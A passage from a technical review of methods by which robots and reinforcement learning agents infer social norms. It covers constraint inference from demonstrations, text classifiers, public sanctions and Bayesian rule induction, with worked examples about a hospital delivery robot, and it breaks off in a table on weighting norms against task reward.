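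Peschl compares such problems with weighted sums by treating the negative of the cost as a second reward. If the constrained problem has an optimal policy, at least one of its optimal policies is Pareto-optimal. A weighted sum can also find this policy if the convex coverage set contains the whole Pareto front, but otherwise it may not. For example, no pair of weights selects the route that squeezes past the tail of the queue, which has returns of 8 and −1.5. A budget of 1.5 does select it, as long as the robot has to use the same route on every trip.

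Hard constraints also avoid a problem with learned rewards, whose scale depends on how consistently the demonstrators behave. If the budget is zero, any positive cost rules an action out, so it doesn't matter whether the learned cost of displacing someone is 1.6 or 3.1.

### Finding the limit that best explains the demonstrations

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model, but they keep the reward fixed and vary the set of constraints, C. In an environment where each action has a certain result, the probability of a trip τ with return R(τ) is

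$$P_C(\tau)=\frac{\exp(R(\tau))\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)},\qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\tau'}\exp(R(\tau'))\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau')$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_C$ is 1 for trips that break no constraint and 0 for the others. Forbidding a trip therefore removes its term from Z and makes every remaining trip more probable. The log-likelihood of N demonstrations is the sum of their returns minus N log Z(C). The returns are fixed, so the best constraints make Z as small as possible without forbidding anything the demonstrators did. The method therefore forbids behaviour that earns high task reward but never appears in the demonstrations.

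Suppose ten porters all go around the queue. The three routes have task returns of 10, 7 and 5, so without constraints their probabilities are proportional to e¹⁰, e⁷ and e⁵.

| What is forbidden | Probability of going around | Log-likelihood of ten such trips |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.047 | −30.5 |
| Pushing through the queue | 0.881 | −1.3 |
| Pushing through and the long way | 1 | 0 |

Forbidding the queue route makes the ten recordings about five trillion times as likely. Forbidding the long way as well makes them slightly more likely still, although no norm forbids it. The highest likelihood always comes from forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated.

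Scobee and Sastry avoid this result by adding small constraints one at a time:

1. List the candidates, each of which forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, such as displacing someone.
2. For each candidate, calculate what share of trips would run into it under the current model.
3. Drop the candidates that any demonstration breaks, and pick the one with the largest share.
4. Calculate how much this constraint reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded trips and the model's trips. If the reduction is above a chosen threshold, keep the constraint and return to step 2. Otherwise discard it and stop.

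Choosing the best candidate constraint at each step may not produce the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that two constraints chosen this way rule out at least 75% as much probability as the best pair would, and that longer lists rule out at least about 63% as much as the best list of the same length.

The threshold matters more in practice. In the robot example, the divergence is 3.05 at first and 0.13 after the ban on pushing through. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their tests, the robot would also forbid the long way. A threshold of 0.2 would prevent this. Wrongly forbidding the long way does no harm until somebody closes the direct corridor, which leaves the robot with no permitted route.

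Scobee and Sastry first tested their algorithm on a 9 × 9 grid, which simulated agents crossed from one corner to another by the shortest permitted path. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified forbidden features, actions and squares, but it missed some constraints. It inferred fewer false constraints when it had more demonstrations. Fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold gave a close fit but many false constraints. In the second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Using a reward already inferred from people crossing the empty room, the algorithm correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden.

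### From single squares to neural networks

Testing candidates one by one is impractical when a robot's position and speed can take any value. Anwar and colleagues therefore train a neural network, ζ, that gives each state and action a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The score of a trip is the product of the scores of its steps, so a single forbidden step is enough to bring it close to zero. Training alternates between the agent and the network:

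1. Train the agent to earn as much task reward as it can while keeping its expected cost, 1 − ζ, below a very small budget.
2. Record trips by the trained agent.
3. Adjust ζ to raise the scores of the demonstrators' steps and lower the scores of the agent's steps.
4. Repeat until the two sets of trips look alike.

The adjustment in step 3 follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

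which has the same form as the rule for learning a reward. The difference is that the agent here already earns the task reward. It does the profitable things the demonstrators avoid, and these are the steps whose scores fall. An extra term pulls all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids no more than it needs to. To save time, Anwar and colleagues reuse recorded trips for several adjustments, and they correct for the fact that an older version of the agent produced them.

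In one test, an agent was meant to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points each time it drove onto a marked tile. An agent with only this reward moved back and forth on one tile and earned more than an expert who drove the laps. An agent that also had constraints learned from the expert drove the laps. The method also reached the experts' level with two simulated robots, a "half-cheetah" and an "ant", where the hidden constraint forbade moving more than three units backwards.

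This method can only approximate hard constraints. The network's output never reaches exactly 1, so every action has at least a small cost, and no policy would satisfy a budget of exactly zero. The designer has to choose a small positive budget, which may not reliably separate these small costs from those of actual norm violations.

Later work has mostly kept this framework. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) builds on the maximum-entropy model. Yue, Li and Liu (2025), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, work out where a learner should explore to narrow down the costs that fit the demonstrations, and bound the number of samples this takes. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu et al. (2025) single out autonomous driving, robot control and sports analytics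 as applications.

### What the passed-up reward cannot settle

Many combinations of reward and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers generally deal with this by assuming they know the reward and then looking for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. If the assumed reward is wrong, they therefore infer false constraints.

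Suppose the designer credits the queue route with a return of 10, but the porters' trolleys jam in a crowd, so the route is worth only 6 to them. With the correct figure, the ten trips around the queue have a log-likelihood of −4.1 without any ban. Forbidding the queue route raises this to −1.3, which makes the recordings about 17 times as likely, compared with five trillion times under the designer's figure. Nearly all the evidence for the ban therefore came from the designer's overestimate of what the porters gave up.

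Ignorance has the same effect, because the sum Z includes every physically possible trip, whether or not the demonstrators knew about it. A porter who has never heard of a short cut through the laundry leaves the same recordings as one who knows it is off limits, or one who avoids it because he dislikes the smell.

The method also does not distinguish what people are forbidden to do from what they are unable to do. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car whose recorded speed never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and whose acceleration never exceeds 4 m/s² because of its engine. The method infers both limits as constraints. This is fine for predicting that car's behaviour, but a designer who transfers the constraints to a car with a better engine will also limit its acceleration to 4 m/s², even though no rule requires it.

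Conversely, an agent cannot infer a norm from demonstrations if the demonstrators had no reason to break it. In Scobee and Sastry's grid, one of the forbidden actions was a diagonal move up and to the left, away from the goal. The agents would hardly ever have made this move anyway, so the algorithm did not infer from its absence that it was forbidden. A hospital robot would likewise fail to learn that it must stay out of the prayer room if the room is not on any porter's route. The gap would become apparent only when someone gave the robot an errand for which the prayer room was a short cut.

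Recording people with many different aims, as Wu and Lin propose, would help with most of these problems. Visitors, for example, have no trolleys that could jam, and the more errands the recordings cover, the more norms will have constrained someone. But the designer then needs a reasonable estimate of the reward for each errand.

### Limits that people sometimes break

The porters in the earlier example pushed through the queue twice in 100 trips. Scobee and Sastry's method would not learn a ban on pushing through from these trips, because it drops any constraint that even one demonstration breaks. They consider this a drawback and suggest that later work relax it. A norm that people usually but not always follow needs a soft constraint, which allows some breaches. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints From Demonstrations* infers such constraints whether or not the outcomes of actions are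 certain.

A soft constraint can take the form of a penalty. If the model includes the known task returns and subtracts θ for each person displaced, two breaches in 100 trips give θ ≈ 3.4. The same recordings gave only 1.6 when the model left out the task, because the penalty did not have to outweigh the three points gained by pushing through. Including the task also removes an absurd result from the last section, where porters who pushed through on half their trips appeared to enjoy displacing people. Their θ rises from −0.35 to 1.4, which is still too low to stop the robot, because it would score 7.1 for pushing through and 7 for going around.

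The designer could instead limit the average number of people displaced per trip, setting α to the porters' rate of 0.04. A robot with this limit would push through on 2% of its trips even in a week with no urgent deliveries, because using the full allowance earns it more reward. A robot with the penalty would push through only when doing so gained more than about 6.8 points, the penalty for displacing two people. If both of the porters' breaches were runs to a cardiac arrest, the penalty matches their behaviour more closely.

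Budgets are also hard to set when the costs come from data. Peschl shows this with two places, one of which pays more but has a true cost of 1, while the other has a cost of 0. The right threshold is 0.5. The agent sees only estimates of the two costs, each with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and picks the better-paying place among those whose estimated cost is within the threshold. Its probability of choosing correctly is

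$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{\sigma}\right)^{2}$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 96% for σ = 0.25 and 71% for σ = 0.5. For σ = 1 it gives 48%. In a further 31% of cases the costly place looks acceptable, and in the remaining 21% neither place does, so the agent has no permitted choice at all.

Peschl concludes that a weighted sum suits learned norms better, especially soft norms that may conflict. The example only partly supports this, because a weighted sum always yields a choice but relies on the same noisy estimates. With σ = 1, the agent would pick the right place only 76% of the time, even if the norm's weight were so large that the task hardly counted.

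### Does a limit need its own algorithm?

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning has three quantities to fit at once: the cost c, the agent's policy π, and a multiplier λ that rises until the agent keeps within its budget. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that one of them is redundant. They write the problem as

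$$\max_{c}\,\max_{\lambda}\,\min_{\pi}\;J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)$$

where J(π, f) is the expected sum of f under policy π, and π_E is the demonstrators' policy. The aim is to find a cost and a multiplier under which the demonstrators do as well as possible compared with the best rival policy. But a cost of 1 with a multiplier of 4 has exactly the same effect as a cost of 4 with a multiplier of 1. If the learner may scale its cost function freely, it can drop λ and learn c alone, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with a known task reward added. The argument does not cover a network like Anwar and colleagues', whose costs cannot exceed 1.

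Hugessen and colleagues tested this on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. They trained each method five times per robot and measured the share of episodes with at least one violation, along with the reward earned before the first violation. They compared average performance using four statistics, including the mean and the median. Plain inverse reinforcement learning had a significantly lower violation rate than the constrained method on three of the four. Its rewards were generally higher, but not always significantly.

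They then made three changes. The most useful was penalising any cost the network assigned to the demonstrators' own steps. The improved version earned significantly more reward than the constrained method on all four statistics and had significantly fewer violations on three.

The improved version also worked with imperfect demonstrators. On the half-cheetah, Hugessen and colleagues used sets of recordings in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the trips broke the limit at least once. Both their method and the constrained one learned to keep violations near zero in all three cases. An older imitation-based method earned no reward before its first violation. A few violations in the data make Scobee and Sastry's algorithm fail, but they need not prevent other methods from learning the limit.

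These results show that the simpler method can compete with the constrained one, and Hugessen and colleagues claim no more than that. The two methods used different algorithms to train the agent, and the constrained method performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues reimplemented it with their own algorithm. Results also varied widely between runs. A further problem for norms is that a line on the floor is about the simplest limit possible, and none of the five robots faced a rule that depends on past events, such as who joined a queue first.

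### Do limits carry over to new tasks better than rewards?

Many limits apply to everyone in a place, whatever their goal. Anwar and colleagues give the example of speed limits, which are the same for all vehicles, and suggest learning a constraint from one agent and applying it to others. They transferred the constraint learned from the ant to two new agents. One was the same ant with two legs disabled, and the other was a simple "point" robot with a different task, moving in a circle.

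Only the constraints from their own method allowed the new agents to reach the experts' level. They compared it with two alternatives: a plain classifier that separated the demonstrators' trips from those of an agent trained on the task reward alone, and a variant of a well-known imitation method. Agents trained with the alternatives' constraints never broke the real limit, yet they earned even less reward than agents that ignored it, probably because the alternatives forbade far too much. A robot that never leaves the pharmacy doesn't push into queues either, so the absence of violations is weak evidence that a robot has learned the norm unless it also does its job.

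This experiment is weaker evidence against learned rewards than it looks, because neither alternative was designed, as AIRL was, to produce a reward that transfers. Hugessen and colleagues argue that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning loses nothing in transfer, since it finds the same cost as the constrained version, up to a constant factor. The designer could then apply that cost as a constraint in the new task and let training find a new multiplier, though they did not test this.

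*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mathematically compares learning a cost with learning a correction, a number added to the task reward so that the demonstrators' behaviour becomes optimal. Learning the correction takes fewer samples, with an upper bound that is smaller by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. Learning a cost takes extra samples to estimate which actions would have earned more than the demonstrators' own, because those are the actions that need a cost.

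However, the correction is less reliable in a new setting. In the robot example, any correction of −3 or below for pushing through makes the porters' choice optimal, because it cancels the three points they gave up. Suppose the learner settles on −4, and the robot then gets a more urgent errand where pushing through is worth 20 and going around is worth 12. With the correction, the scores are 16 and 12, so the robot pushes through. If it had learned a cost with a budget of zero, it would still go around. Yue, Wang and colleagues prove more generally that transferred costs preserve safety in the critical regions that the old and new environments share, and that differences in reward or in the effects of actions can cancel a transferred correction. Their experiments agree with these results.

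Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate how a number is learned from how it is used. The −4 fails because the robot adds it to the new reward unchanged. If the designer follows Hugessen and colleagues' advice and treats it as a cost of 4 with a zero budget, training will raise the multiplier above 2, and the robot will go around. The instruction to accept no breach, whatever the reward, carries over well, and the designer can attach it to a cost from either method. The cost still has to be right in the new place. A ban on the left-hand side of one corridor, learned because the queue always stood there, would be no use in another corridor.

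A learned limit can also carry over to tasks where it should not apply. The ten porters were delivering routine medicines, and their recordings contain no case in which a patient's life depended on the quickest route. The recordings are equally consistent with a norm that always forbids pushing through a queue and one that makes an exception for emergencies. The algorithm returns the same hard constraint whichever norm the porters follow, so a robot that obeys it on an urgent blood delivery will wait behind people who would gladly have let it pass.

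## Learning norms from text and from other people's sanctions

The robot might learn from the hospital's rulebook, or from a story about a nurse, whether urgent blood may pass a queue. It would also have evidence if people in queues scolded those who push past with linen but never those who push past with blood. Collecting such evidence doesn't require anyone to do the robot's job or anything like it.

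### A classifier trained on a children's comic

*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) takes its norms from stories. A normative prior is a model that biases an agent towards actions that fit a society's norms. The prior in this paper is a text classifier that Frazier and others had trained earlier on *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip about two boys. Gallant always behaves well and Goofus always badly, so the text is already labelled. The classifier takes a sentence such as "He finished his chores before playing" and returns two scores, L_norm for normative and L_¬norm for non-normative. It reached up to 90% accuracy on the comic, and 83% and 85% on two other collections of text without further training.

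The agents play text games in which the program lists the permitted commands at each step and the agent picks one. A classifier may react to the wording of a command, so the researchers paid 50 people online to describe the commands in their own words. Each command has three of these descriptions, and the program passes a random one to the classifier.

### Adding, multiplying and re-ranking

Al Nahian and colleagues argue that adding the classifier's score to the task reward produces a sum that is hard to tune. The two rewards may have different scales, and the agent may favour one of them or settle on a compromise that is neither normative nor gets the task done. For example, suppose an agent working as a post-office clerk earns 1 point for stamping a form and loses one form's reward by helping a customer. The clerk never gives up a form to help if the bonus for helping is 0.9, but helps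 at every opportunity if the bonus is 1.1. In the second case, if it can help the same customer repeatedly, it may never stamp the forms.

However, the researchers did not test a sum. Two of their agents, GG-pos and GG-mix, multiply the task reward by the classifier's output:

$$R_{\text{pos}}=R_{\text{task}}\times L_{\text{norm}},\qquad R_{\text{mix}}=R_{\text{task}}\times\big(L_{\text{norm}}-L_{\neg\text{norm}}\big)$$

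Multiplying is also a problem because many actions earn no task reward, and zero times any score is zero. For example, helping a customer earns nothing under either formula, however highly the classifier rates it.

The third agent, GG-shaped, leaves the task reward alone and uses a technique called policy shaping. Its neural network gives each permitted action a a score L_a, and a higher score makes the action more likely. Before the agent chooses, the program changes each score to

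$$L'_a=L_a\times\big(L_{\text{norm}}-L_{\neg\text{norm}}\big)$$

This can make helping more likely even though it earns nothing. But when the scores are negative, multiplying them by the classifier's output can make the action that the classifier rates higher less likely. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so the clerk stamps 73% of the time whether the scores for stamping and helping are 2 and 1 or −1 and −2. Suppose the classifier's output is 0.5 for stamping and 2 for helping. The first pair of scores becomes 1 and 2, and the clerk now helps 73% of the time. The second pair becomes −0.5 and −4, and the clerk helps only 3% of the time. Adding the classifier's output to the scores would avoid this.

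### What happened in three small worlds

Al Nahian and colleagues built three games, each with a different conflict between task and norm. In Playground World, a child gets ready for a match and can also help or interrupt teammates. In Superhero World, the hero can stop a bank robbery by a short, violent route or a longer, peaceful one. In Clerk World, helping people reduces the clerk's task reward.

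All the agents reached the maximum task reward in the first two games. In Superhero World, the agent with only the task reward preferred the violent route, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful one. GG-shaped also favoured the peaceful route, but less consistently. In Clerk World, GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone, as expected from the zero in their formulas. GG-shaped helped far more often, but earned only about 40% of the highest task reward that any agent achieved.

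The Playground result is harder to interpret. GG-pos and GG-shaped chose normative actions about 40% of the time, but the researchers counted as normative every permitted action that was neither on the shortest route to the goal nor a cause of failure. Taken literally, this definition includes interrupting a teammate. The figure may therefore show only that the agents often left their task.

The classifier's scores suggest the same caution. These are averages over the different descriptions of each action:

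| Action | Normative | Non-normative |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
| Call the police | 0.370 | 0.261 |
| Shoot the robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 |
| Beat the informant | 0.266 | 0.290 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 |

The gap between the two columns ranks annoying teammates as more acceptable than calling the police, and walking south as worse than beating an informant. One likely reason is that people write about behaviour that stands out. A comic about a very good boy and a very bad one contains little about actions like walking south, but a classifier with only two labels must still rate such actions as closer to one label than the other.

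The wording of the descriptions also changed what the agents did. When the researchers trained GG-mix in Superhero World on one set of descriptions at a time, it strongly preferred peaceful actions with two of the sets and mixed peaceful and violent actions with the third. For a hospital robot, "the robot went round the patients" and "the robot ignored the patients" could describe the same trip. This problem would arise on every trip, since something has to turn the robot's movements into sentences before a text classifier can judge them.

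Text also reflects the norms of the people who wrote it. Al Nahian and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier learned Western norms, some of which may be out of date. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* argues that parenting norms in children's stories from even ten years ago may have gone out of fashion, and that robots trained on them could help keep obsolete norms alive. Designers can retrain the classifier on newer text, but they first have to notice that a norm has changed.

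### Larger games and general language models

Other researchers built much larger tests of the same kind. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels for the player's actions. They found that a language model with some knowledge of everyday morality could steer agents away from immoral actions without lowering their game scores. In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes. They used language models to label the scenes and found the models more accurate than human annotators. They also found some tension between earning reward and behaving ethically, which they reduced by using language models to steer the agents.

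General language models can also infer a norm from what a group does and put it into words. In *Social Contract AI*, Fränken, Kwok and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-4 in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Simulated players followed a hidden instruction, such as to make selfish offers. GPT-4 read records of their games, wrote down the policy it inferred, then played by it. After one revision, its offers closely matched the group's. When 80% of the players were selfish and 20% altruistic, each run adopted one faction's policy, selfish in about 80% of runs and altruistic in the rest.

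The inferred norms did not carry over well. The assistant learned a selfish policy from games about dollars, but when it had to divide grams of medicine, its offers moved strongly towards altruism, the starting tendency the researchers had given it. People may well share medicine by different norms from money, but the recorded games contained no information about those norms, so the assistant fell back on its starting tendency. A designer who saw only its generous offers could easily think it had learned them from the group.

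### Norm mining, and the trouble with obedient people

Norm mining is the extraction of norms from records. Alcaraz reviews methods based on counting, probability and language processing. A counting method treats a behaviour as a possible norm once it occurs often enough. A Bayesian method compares the odds that a norm exists with the odds that it doesn't, so it can tolerate some violations. Other methods search contracts, laws and messages for words such as "must" and "may not". One tool extracted norms from bug reports in open-source software projects with 73% precision (the share of extracted norms that were correct) and 74% recall (the share of norms present that it found).

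Text is the easier source when somebody has written the norm down. Alcaraz points out that an agent that only watches behaviour may miss prohibitions that everyone obeys. An agent that learns by trial and error will find them, but only by violating them first. Asking members of the group is safer but difficult to implement well. An agent can also learn from sanctions, provided that someone else breaks the norm.

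### Learning from who gets punished

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that learn from every sanction in their group. The researchers assume that sanctions are public, like one-star reviews. The agents move around a simulated field, and each can fire a beam at others nearby. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit before the mark fades removes the target for 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

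Whenever one agent has another in range, it has a chance to punish. Firing counts as disapproval and not firing counts as approval. Each agent trains its own neural network, Ψ, to predict from the scene just before the decision whether the group would disapprove. The agent then receives an extra reward Ω on top of its task reward:

$$\Omega=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \text{if it fires and } \Psi\ge 0.5\\ -\beta & \text{if it fires and } \Psi<0.5\\ 0 & \text{if it does not fire}\end{cases}$$

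In the main experiments, β is twice α. Agents get the extra reward for punishing as the group does, not for obeying the norm. They learn to obey because others punish them when they don't.

Training gives the punished and unpunished cases equal total weight, even when punished cases are much rarer, and this affects which behaviour the network classes as disapproved. Suppose the group has 10,000 chances to punish and uses 200 of them. Idle agents, who eat without planting, account for 1,000 of the chances and 100 of the punishments. They make up half of the punished cases but only 9.2% of the unpunished ones, so a well-trained network returns 0.5/(0.5 + 0.092), or about 0.84, for them. This output favours punishing idle agents, although the group left them unpunished nine times out of ten. The network therefore identifies behaviour that the group punishes more often than average, even if that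 behaviour usually goes unpunished.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested these agents in two games. In the first, agents can replant berry patches in red, green or blue, and each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers. Everyone therefore gains if the group settles on one colour, but half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries and the other half from green ones. Each agent also has an incentive to eat rather than plant. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so others can see what they have been doing. The second game has two kinds of pollution, and apples grow only if the agents concentrate on cleaning up the same kind.

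Groups with the new architecture coordinated better and earned more reward than groups of ordinary learners in both games, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. They punished about as often as the ordinary learners in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, so their advantage came from changing whom they punished rather than from punishing less.

The researchers then tested two changes to the design in the pollution game. When each agent learned only from sanctions it had observed itself, the group still did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as with public sanctions. When the networks kept learning throughout training, instead of stopping at a fixed point, the group's reward rose early and then fell quickly. This may be because once punishment has suppressed an act, the network gets no more examples of it and forgets that the group disapproves. A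 hospital robot could have the same problem with a norm that everyone respects, because nobody would be punished for breaking it.

Sanctions can also sustain a norm that serves nobody well. Some groups in the berry game settled on blue, although every agent preferred red or green. If many agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who don't plant, the networks learn to classify planting blue as approved, and the group keeps planting it. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that there may be games in which their agents would select only harmful or deeply unfair norms. In a hospital, if staff scold the robot for blocking doctors but never for blocking cleaners, a classifier trained on their complaints will correctly predict that blocking cleaners goes unpunished, but that prediction is a poor guide to how the robot should treat cleaners.

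A hospital robot shouldn't punish patients, so it could not use this reward unchanged. A designer could instead apply the classifier to the robot's own actions and subtract a penalty for predicted disapproval, which is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose. But silence would then count as approval, and a patient may be too ill or too polite to complain. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* also notes that metanorms, the informal rules about enforcement, vary substantially across societies. A robot that learned from complaints in an outspoken town could therefore mistake silence in a more reserved town for permission.

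### Rules that serve no purpose

Some enforced norms are arbitrary, such as what colour to wear to a funeral. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies whether such rules help or hinder learning. The agents collect berries worth 4 points each, but one type is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. The delay makes it hard to learn which type caused the loss.

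The researchers compared three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating the poisonous berry was taboo, and any agent that ate one appeared to the others in a different colour. The third added a taboo on a harmless berry. In every condition, an agent could fire a beam that took 35 points from its target, but the shooter lost 20 points each time. If the target had broken a taboo, the shooter also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15.

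With these payoffs, firing is worthwhile only if the chance that the target has broken a taboo is above 20/35, or about 57%. Eating a taboo berry for its 4 points stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 4/35, or about 11%. So the agents need to learn to aim at the right targets, but they don't need to catch every offender.

The taboo on the poisonous berry helped the agents because punishment spared them from having to discover the delayed effect themselves. Adding the pointless taboo helped further, as agents learned to punish violations and comply with taboos faster and more stably, and they achieved better outcomes in the middle stages of learning. Köster and colleagues attribute this to the extra practice a second taboo gives agents in punishing, which takes the same skill for both berries.

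The environment supplied the list of taboos, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce and obey given rules, not how they discover them. It also shows a limit of sanctions as evidence, because the two taboos look the same to an agent until it connects the berry with the poison. A robot that learned only from sanctions would have the same difficulty distinguishing between a rule that protects patients and a rule about which hand to use when offering a tray. It could usually obey both safely, but if it had to break one, it would have no good basis for choosing which.

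### Inferring rules instead of scores

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, replace the neural network with a list of possible rules. A prohibition forbids certain effects of an action, such as moving onto a square with apples in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The learner assumes that everyone shares the same norms while pursuing their own interests, and after watching others act it updates its belief in each rule ν:

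$$P_{\text{new}}(\nu)\;\propto\;P(\text{observed actions}\mid\nu)\;P_{\text{old}}(\nu)$$

The learner estimates the first factor by planning as if it were the other agent, with and without the rule, and assuming that the other agent is more likely to take actions with higher value.

We can apply this to the hospital queue, where the task returns are 10, 7 and 5. Suppose breaking a rule against pushing in takes 6 points off a porter's return. The probability that a porter goes around the queue is 4.7% without the rule and 84% with it, so each trip around the queue multiplies the odds that the rule exists by about 18. A robot that initially gives the rule a 5% probability raises this to 49% after seeing one trip, 94% after two and 99.7% after three. If the next porter pushes through, the probability drops only to 93%, whereas Scobee and Sastry's method would drop the rule after this one violation.

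In the main experiment, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five norms, and it considered 68 possible rules. It learned most of the five within 300 steps. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast this with the millions of steps that other methods take to learn from sanctions. But their learner started with a list that contained the right rules and a reasonably accurate model of how its world works, and a robot in a hospital would not automatically have either.

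The learner also accepted many rules that didn't exist. With all five norms in force, it found 83% of them by the end, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, when in fact the others cleaned the river so regularly that it never got that dirty. Constraint inference can make the same mistake. The learner also judged each rule separately, so it could accept several overlapping versions of the same norm.

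A norm that people try but fail to follow causes the opposite error. One rule required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples, but they had to chase the cleaners to do so and often failed. After 300 steps, the learner's average belief in this rule was only 0.4. A human observer would probably have guessed from the chase that the farmer owed something.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also replaced old agents with inexperienced ones to see whether norms would last. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Obligations tended to die out even with lifespans of 600 steps, partly because each applied to a single role and newcomers had fewer chances to see it. In another test, three agents with no established norms observed one another, tried out possible rules, and converged on a shared set of rules, many of which had no use.

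None of these experiments included sanctions. The agents complied because the designers gave them an internal penalty for breaking any norm they believed in. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that the lack of sanctions matters less for machines than for people, since designers can often build in the motivation to comply. Sanctions could still help by providing evidence. A complaint about someone who moved while the river was dirty would support the false rule, and several such moves without a complaint would count against it.

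### Pedestrians and vehicles

Explicit rules suit situations with distinct actions and deadlines. When a pedestrian and a driver approach the same crossing, they adjust to each other continuously, and neither may be able to say what rule they followed. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,456 such encounters between 96 people in a computer game. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. The first to cross received another 50. In a collision, both players lost all their points, and the driver lost a further 100 and the pedestrian a further 150.

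Yang and colleagues sorted the encounters by the players' combined score and looked for what distinguished the successful ones. They found three regularities. The outcome became predictable early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first. They measured predictability by the entropy

$$h=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

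where p_i are the estimated probabilities that the pedestrian goes first, the vehicle goes first, or the two collide. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. They expressed each player's attitude as an angle, from 0° for pure self-interest to 90° for pure altruism. In successful encounters, the two angles added up to about 90°.

The researchers then trained two reinforcement learning agents. The first received rewards for progress and its expected score, with penalties for changing speed and for the estimated risk of a collision. The second also had norm terms, which penalised it when the outcome stayed uncertain for too long or the two angles did not add up to 90°, and rewarded it for raising the players' combined expected score. By the end of training, the estimated probability of a collision was about 0.15 for the first agent and 0.05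 for the second. In a tournament of ten programs, the second agent achieved the highest individual and combined scores. The first agent's individual score was fairly high, but its combined score was notably lower.

This is the most direct evidence here that rewards based on human norms can improve coordination, but the comparison doesn't isolate the norms. The second agent's penalty for collision risk was twice the first's, and its reward for combined score would make an agent more considerate even without the other terms. The second agent's reward had no separate term for the third regularity, which concerns who has the advantage. Both agents played only against other programs.

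Yang and colleagues did test other programs with people. These were small networks trained to imitate a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under different instructions. When 24 new participants played against them, the version whose instructions included the three regularities had nearly four times the combined score of the version given only a neutral description of the game. It also scored 43% above pairs of people in the first experiment. However, it scored only 12% above a version told to prioritise avoiding collisions over crossing first, so that instruction alone would have brought most of the improvement over the neutral version.

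The study also tested how well language models apply unstated norms. When given only the neutral description, three of the five models raised the estimated collision risk above the human level without becoming more likely to cross first. A model that can judge a written account of an encounter at a crossing may still slow down at the wrong moment.

Programs trained to copy the human players did worse than the one given the three regularities. The program that copied only the most successful encounters did worse than those that copied a wider range, probably because it had no examples of recovering from a bad start. Yang and colleagues conclude that designers need to represent norms explicitly, because imitating recorded movements cannot recover them. But they found their three regularities in the same recordings, by comparing encounters that went well with ones that went badly. The recordings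 therefore contained the norms, but the copying programs lacked the scores the researchers used to identify which encounters had gone well.

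## Setting the weight between the task and the norms

The designer has to decide how much a norm reward counts against the task, whether that reward comes from demonstrations, text or sanctions. In the hospital corridor example, suppose the task has a weight of 1 and the norm has a weight of w. Pushing through the queue then scores 10 − 2w and going around scores 7, so the robot goes around once w exceeds 1.5.

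### A weight tuned in one corridor

The figure of 1.5 is the three points of task return that the robot gains by pushing through, divided by the two people it displaces. It does not measure how much queues matter. Anything that changes this ratio also changes the weight the robot needs.

| Setting | Returns if it breaks the norm (task, norm) | Returns if it keeps the norm (task, norm) | Weight needed |
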